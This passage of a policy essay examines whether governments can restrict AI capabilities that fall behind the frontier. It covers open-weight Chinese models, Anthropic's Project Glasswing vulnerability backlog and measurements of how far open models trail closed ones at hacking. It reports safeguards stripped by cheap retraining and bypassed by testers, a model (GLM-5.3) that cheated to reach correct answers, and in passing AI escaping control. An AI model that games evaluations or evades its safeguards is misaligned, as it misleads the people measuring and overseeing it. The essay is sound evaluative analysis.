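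They recommend oversight of companies, cloud providers and the systems that others build on top of a model, along with efforts to make society more resilient. They also think existing rules for frontier models remain useful, but they do not conclude that governments should restrict weaker models. Their evidence gives good support to the view that old models can become more dangerous, but it is much less informative about whether a ban would work.

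### Small and hidden models

In a Cambridge dissertation from July 2024, Kembery makes a broader case for looking past the frontier. Kembery uses the name "Big Compute" for the frontier camp's assumptions, such as that only a few companies can afford to build dangerous models. Kembery accepts that the evidence so far supports these assumptions, but expects five developments to weaken them: smaller models, hidden models, augmented models (older ones that users improve with prompts, tools or extra training), decentralised computing and open weights.

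The point about small models depends on the cost of training. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, so matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029. That is a fall of almost fourfold a year, about the same as better methods and cheaper chips together produced in the earlier worked example.

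A regulator can miss a model in several ways. The model may be too small for the reporting threshold, it may be large enough but its developer doesn't report it, or it may come from a country with different rules and reach users over the internet. The first and third are legal, and even diligent enforcement against large American companies would not find those models.

The evidence for decentralised computing was weak when Kembery wrote. Akash, a marketplace where people rent out spare computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips at the time, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Kembery acknowledges that such networks did not yet play a significant role in AI, but includes them because investment was growing.

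Kembery thinks the word "frontier" is misleading and prefers "high water mark", since people still use the models below the mark and can improve them. Kembery's dissertation suggests that computing marketplaces let people rent a modest amount of computing power anonymously and ask for identification above that. Kembery also wants researchers to measure how much a given level of access helps attackers, and wants small platforms protected from regulation if it hardly helps. If a dangerous ability ever needed no more computing power than a smartphone has, governments would have to police almost every device in the world, which Kembery regards as impossible.

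### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

American legislators have come to the question of models behind the frontier through a different concern, American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report on the subject. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation began in April and looked at where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them.

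The committees used three American companies as case studies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They collected documents, written answers and records of the companies' own tests of AI models. In a foreword published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen say they also received classified briefings, met privately with federal agencies and academics, and consulted cybersecurity executives and frontier AI developers.

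Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the report's five main findings. Chinese open-weight models are common in the American economy but hard to trace. They made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Much of their quality comes from distilling American models, which federal agencies believe six Chinese developers did on an industrial scale. Beijing supports low prices and open release to make other countries dependent. Finally, the security risks are growing.

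Airbnb, for example, runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in uses that cost at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and the committees do not seem to accuse any of the three of breaking the law.

The report makes two arguments, one about security and one about dependence. The security argument is that powerful hacking tools are now free. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete software attacks on its own, about as well as the Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic had withheld from the public five months before. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable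 open-weight model yet for hacking. After about $4,400 of retraining, the model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also mention break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

The dependence argument compares the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect Chinese AI companies to raise prices or tighten their terms once customers rely on them. They point out that some licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

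I find the Huawei comparison weaker than the chairmen do, because open weights can't be recalled once released, which makes them risky but also protects their users. Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working on American servers if Beijing banned exports of new versions. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that one built into a larger system might take up to six months, whereas carriers needed years to replace their equipment. A company could still fall behind if it lost access to later versions, but that is a much milder form of dependence.

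The two arguments also call for different remedies. The 12 recommendations described in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The ban would protect users from flawed or biased models. That concern is reasonable, since independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. But the ban would not stop a criminal from downloading Zhipu's model at home.

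The American initiative might even make the hacking problem worse. Anyone could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too, so publishing one with the same skills would give attackers another tool. The chairmen could fairly reply that attackers already have Zhipu's model, so an equally capable American one would add little. But the initiative aims to compete, and that reply no longer holds if the American model is better than the Chinese one.

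The interests behind the chairmen's appeal matter. The House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, had published a policy framework, *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), the year before, and the frontier developers whom the chairmen consulted lose business to cheap Chinese models. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, reports that the chairmen made their appeal hours after President Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping. None of this makes the security findings wrong, and the measurement agency's assessment of Zhipu's model doesn't depend on a competitor's word. The claims about Beijing's long-term intentions deserve more caution.

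### What a delay is worth

The most serious objection to restricting a fixed capability, which underlies Toner's uranium comparison, is that the restriction must become more invasive every year while working less well. Toner reads *Superintelligence Strategy* as recommending that governments keep up such a restriction indefinitely.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that nonproliferation need not be permanent, because it gives society time to become more resilient. This puts the two sides quite close, since Toner also supports limited, targeted efforts to delay the spread of a capability and values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. When Toner presses other advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two.

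The table's invented numbers illustrate what such a delay might be worth. Suppose the common model causes 1,000 expected deaths a year until defences are ready, defences take three years to build, and the model spreads one year after the capability first appears. Society is then exposed for two years, with 2,000 expected deaths. Delaying the spread by one year prevents half of them, and delaying it by two years prevents them all. If nobody builds the defences, each year of delay still saves 1,000 lives, but the government needs more surveillance for each further year, indefinitely. A restriction is therefore easiest to defend when it comes with a plan for using the extra time and a date or condition for ending it.

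Any delay also lasts only until one capable developer publishes its model's weights. Zhipu released the strongest open-weight hacking model despite being on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. An American ban on publishing models of that strength would now achieve little, because Zhipu's weights are already available and American law does not apply to what Zhipu publishes next. A ban could do more to delay the release of models with abilities that no open-weight model has yet, provided Chinese developers hold back as well.

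## The case for preparing society instead of restricting access

Toner thinks governments should plan for events like Zhipu's release of a strong hacking model, because they can't reliably prevent them. She accepts most of the restrictionists' reasoning, including that AI may soon make it much easier to hack a power grid or build a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she rejects long-term nonproliferation because control would have to reach ever more people, as in her uranium comparison. She is also impatient with open-source advocates who argue only that control is impractical, because the attacks would still be a problem.

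Toner's alternative is to make the most of the adaptation buffer, which in her account runs from when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming to when it is widely available. Better forecasting would start the buffer earlier, and the limited delays she accepts would end it later. Companies can improve forecasts by running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Toner thinks the buffer has already started for AI that can help novices make known pathogens, and cites OpenAI's judgement that its Deep Research models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

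To prepare for hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software before attackers have equivalent models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is not an expert.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and AI systems that may escape control, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could develop faster than the defences if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, the kind of gain Goemans and colleagues describe. Toner's argument also leaves out AI takeover. She suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because takeover sounds outlandish,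 which makes them appear to defend permanent surveillance.

### Will cheap models catch up with the best ones?

Toner's argument assumes only that each capability gets cheaper. The working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, goes further and argues that a developer on a small, fixed budget will eventually come close to matching the best models. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) sets out the argument.

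They imagine two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training. The leader multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, while the "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The researchers compare the two models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as compute rises, but each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute. In simplified form:

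loss = floor + *k* × compute^(−*α*)

Here the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *k* and *α* are constants. If a dollar buys *g* times as much effective compute each year, the gap between the two models after *t* years is proportional to *g*^(−*αt*) − (3.6*g*)^(−*αt*). The gap widens at first but must eventually close, because both terms shrink towards zero. The table below sets *g* to 4, assuming that better methods double effective compute every eight months and that chips double in value for money every two years. It sets *α* to 0.15 for illustration.

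| Years | Leader's spending | Gap, as a share of the removable error at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 14% |
| 3 | $47,000 | 23% |
| 5 | $600,000 | 22% |
| 10 | $370 million | 11% |
| 15 | $220 billion | 4% |

The result is only about loss, and a small difference in loss can separate a model that breaks into a system from one that doesn't. The researchers name contests between adversaries as a possible exception, and hacking is such a contest. They are also unsure whether their model holds for systems that learn from synthetic data instead of imitating people. They describe their evidence from commercial models as suggestive but sparse.

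If they are right, limits on large computing clusters will matter less over time, as Toner expects. But they draw a partly different lesson, that governments may need to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as chips. Toner would probably see that as another step towards watching everyone.

### Resilience and marginal risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argue that restriction can itself make society less safe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure or theft could do enormous damage. They prefer to build resilience by placing defences close to the targets of attacks. A persuasive email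 can serve marketing or fraud, and the model writing it has no way to distinguish the two. A mail filter has a better chance because it can check the sender, the link and thousands of similar messages.

Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because a criminal can start using a new model immediately, while a hospital has to find a budget, test the change and train its staff. If organisations adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor think, defenders need a longer buffer to prepare.

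Kapoor's earlier paper with Rishi Bommasani and others, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), sets out a six-step test of an open model's marginal risk, which many people now use. An analyst should name the threat, describe how attackers manage without open models, describe the existing defences, show what the models add, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. Most of the research they reviewed skipped some of these steps. In their examples, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can run the same searches, and a considerable marginal risk from sexual deepfakes.

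The test is still useful, but the answer for hacking has changed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Zhipu's model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it can also help defenders.

Marginal risk also depends on what is already available, so another open model as strong as GLM-5.3 would now add little risk. If each new model is only slightly stronger than the last, every release can pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk grows a great deal. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

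*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, offers a way to decide how to respond to a risk that has already spread, which the marginal-risk test does not. It sorts responses into those that make harmful use less likely, those that stop it from causing harm, and those that limit the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be prosecuting the gang, patching the software and keeping offline copies of patient records. The offline copies work no matter which model the attacker used.

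### Project Glasswing

The best test so far of whether defenders use a buffer is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to share the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders. It began with about 50 partners and later added 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Cyber Magazine (2026).

Anthropic's main worry was exploits, the working attacks built from software flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 41 old flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in 21 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions. On a larger set of 898 flaws, it succeeded 157 times within two hours using the intended flaw, compared with 15 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

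These are Anthropic's own researchers, but outsiders broadly agree about exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of three to thirteen. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

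Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox came from the same programme. Outsiders can't see how many of the partners' other flaws have been fixed, because companies often repair their own products quietly.

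Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Because the code is public, outsiders can follow the repairs. The May figures combine Anthropic's update with its public tally as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
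| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled.

The security company VulnCheck was harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where its researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with just 15 added since early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Garrity asked whether Anthropic's claims were overhyped.

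The two sides mostly agree about the number of reports, since 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, but they differ over what counts as fixed. KIberblick, a small German trade site, points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the 217 are among the 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. By Anthropic's broader count, patches rose from 421 in early September to 629 in November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick notes, and Anthropic sells the model. The broader count is probably the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, about seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

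### Why finding was faster than fixing

Someone has to check each candidate flaw, write a report, and design and release a repair, which users have to install. Six outside security firms check findings for Anthropic, which calls this human review the slowest step. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes flaws that others had already reported and ones that maintainers don't plan to fix. It therefore overstates how many reports were useful.

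Maintainers' experiences with vulnerability reports differ widely. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool and one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. By contrast, the programmer who writes as pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, received 372 reports about radare2, a program analysis tool, and spotted no false positives. But even accurate reports can overwhelm a volunteer like pancake, who maintains radare2 alone as a hobby and has a policy of fixing known flaws within a day.

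Claude's severity ratings added to the maintainers' work. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would have had little idea which flaws to fix first.

Models can also write patches, though not yet dependably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* describes how Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Ordinary flaws may be easier to patch. Anthropic reported that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch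 more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code and didn't need anyone else's permission.

The buffer was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as strong as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 was public by 17 September, less than four months after that prediction and a little over five months after Glasswing began. Anthropic was giving maintainers the customary 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which used up more than half of the buffer.

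On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company says that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for three months. Anthropic will wait 30 more days before publishing serious reports that are already overdue. The shorter deadlines may speed up some repairs, but if a flaw isn't repaired, publication reveals it even to attackers without a good model. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

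VulnCheck found that criminals had so far exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But there would also be few attacks if the head start had worked, so the number is weak evidence for either explanation.

Defenders used the time, but unevenly. Companies that control their own code and can pay engineers made many repairs, while volunteers fell behind. Glasswing also didn't attempt much of what Toner recommends, such as preparing thousands of water companies and hospitals, which must install a patch before it protects them.

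### The objection from pandemics

People who favour restriction could accept all this for software and still argue that pandemics leave too little time to adapt. Mozilla can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. That is twice as long as Glasswing's head start, and the work could begin only once the virus was known. A new pathogen also spreads by itself, so one successful attack can harm people everywhere. In the expected-harm formula, the severity may be so high that a handful of extra people able to start a pandemic would add more harm than any number of new hackers.

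Toner proposes preparing before anyone knows which pathogen will come. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and fund antivirals that work against many viruses. They can also require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which controls a material instead of an AI model. Most of these measures would help in a natural pandemic too, so the money isn't wasted if a terrorist attack never happens. Restriction faces the same deadline, because the capability gets cheaper even while governments limit access to it.

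This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that preparation would be enough. Software defenders had a strong model, money and an easy way to distribute repairs, and they still built up a backlog of thousands. Defenders against pandemics have a harder job and slower tools, so an extra year of delay is probably worth much more in biology than in hacking.

Toner's position leaves room for a delay of that kind, but it is hard to decide when the delay should end. A government could stockpile masks in a year or two, so a restriction that lasted until the masks were ready would be limited. Researchers have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine for decades, and a restriction that lasted until they succeeded might never end.

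## How far weaker models trail the frontier and how fast they catch up

The time that hospitals, utilities and vaccine makers have to prepare depends largely on the capability lag, the time between an ability first appearing at the frontier and appearing in a weaker or open-weight model. Recent measurements mostly show the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

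### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers give many models the same tests, take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to match its score

Epoch AI's general index combines scores from many tests into one number. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found a gap of three months, or 7 points.

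Estimates of the lag vary considerably with the models compared. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has 151.6 points. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), which puts Kimi K2.6 between five and eight months behind. The 8-point gap is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month average is therefore rough and may be too low.

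The choice of test matters at least as much. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, compared GLM-5.2 with several American models. These are some of the scores, in per cent, from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
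| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits from known flaws (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scores close to 100% on the mathematics problems, so the test can't reveal any gap between them. The gap is much wider on the private programming test, which CAISI wrote and kept secret so that no developer could train on it. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on that test. Public tests can overstate a trailing model's ability because the answers leak into training data or because developers practise for them.

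CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a method that also helps examiners mark school exams. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task at the same time. In simplified form:

odds that a model solves a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If a model has even odds of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points stronger has ten-to-one odds, or about a 91% chance. The method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests. On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. At hacking, it was about level with Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of four months.

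Release dates also distort the count, because companies finish models before releasing them and keep some back. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* relays Epoch AI's caveat that the published gap probably understates the real one for this reason. If a developer tests a finished model privately for three months, a follower four months behind the release is seven months behind the model. Only the developer and the people it tells about the model can use the extra three months.

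For misuse, on the other hand, the measured lag may overstate the gap. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the most each model could do, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. When CAISI gave models ten exploit-building tasks under normal conditions, GLM-5.2 never refused. A criminal who couldn't get past an American company's safeguards might get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is the weaker model.

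### Measurements of hacking ability

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI ran models on 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally need a specialist with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

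AISI also used cyber ranges, which are practice networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

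AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the ranges than to the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly stronger than its results suggest.

The open-weight models were cheaper to use. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so one attempt by Opus 4.5 cost as much as about 45 by V4-Pro. Extra attempts help a lot on tasks that the weaker model sometimes solves, but not on tasks that it never solves.

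Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published between those dates, reports the model's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 Chrome flaws that Anthropic's researchers had also used to test Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 never built a full exploit, one that runs code of the attacker's choosing, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

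On The Last Ones, an attack on a practice network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, 22 runs would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence of the true rate, and the practice network has no defenders who might notice the failed runs. The testers called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

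Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Lyptus Research measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can handle by how many hours they would take a human. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Open models trailed the frontier by about 5.7 months across 291 tasks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects the group's findings, adds two later results, one on hacking and one on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The table lists the measurements together.

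| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 only | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026, GLM-5.2 only | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
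| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The gap between weaker models and the frontier shows no clear trend. The general gap measured by Epoch AI grew by a month, the hacking gap measured by AISI shrank by two or three months, and the differences between methods are as large as the changes over time. But none of the gaps measured in 2026 is close to a year.

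### GLM-5.3

Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the two models share a base model and every gain came from post-training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, which takes most of the computing, and then post-train it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Z.ai published these scores.

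| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the two American models at finding flaws but was well behind them at building exploits, even though it had more than doubled its predecessor's exploit-building scores. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had deliberately developed some of that ability by letting the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments.

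Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing and offered the sensitive functions only to selected security partners. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of the AI governance organisation Concordia AI said he believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

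On 29 September Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. The difference between those rates, 12% and 14%, could be due to chance. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In July AISI had declined to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, soon did so on this test.

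Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers' results point in the same direction. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's method may be a little more generous, since it gave GLM-5.2 24.4% and CAISI gave it 21.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("China's open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's attack-code ability").

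The security company Irregular got more mixed results from GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model cheated to reach some answers, which can raise a score above a model's real ability. Z.ai says it took precautions against this in its own hacking tests, such as limiting which websites the model could reach.

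Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is compatible with Anthropic's result, because a model can match Mythos Preview on one kind of task while trailing it on the average of many. For a specific danger, performance on the relevant task matters more than the average. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model half a year behind the frontier, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

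### How followers catch up

In the earlier worked example, a developer that spent a tenth as much as the leader stayed about 2.1 years behind. The real gap in spending is at least that large. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Yet the measured lag is only about a quarter of what the example predicts. The example assumed that followers get no help from the leaders' work when training their models, but in practice they get a good deal.

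DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer catching up. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its very uncertain guess for o1 is ten times as much. DeepSeek had invented methods that reduced the computing needed for training, and OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense. Ho warns that many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated. R1's release also led several Chinese laboratories to start publishing their models' weights.

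Knowledge can spread when researchers change jobs, talk to one another or reconstruct a method from public hints. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But copying takes time, because a follower must work out what the leader did and then train its own model, which may take three months. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their model weights. Ho therefore doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

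Distillation favours followers more. Ho guesses that it lets a developer reach broadly similar performance with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. It also needs little data by the field's standards. Researchers can distil R1 with about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. The evidence about individual models is often weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment.

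Distillation can't transfer all of a large model's knowledge to a small one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Ho compares their scores. Size here means the number of weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
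| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
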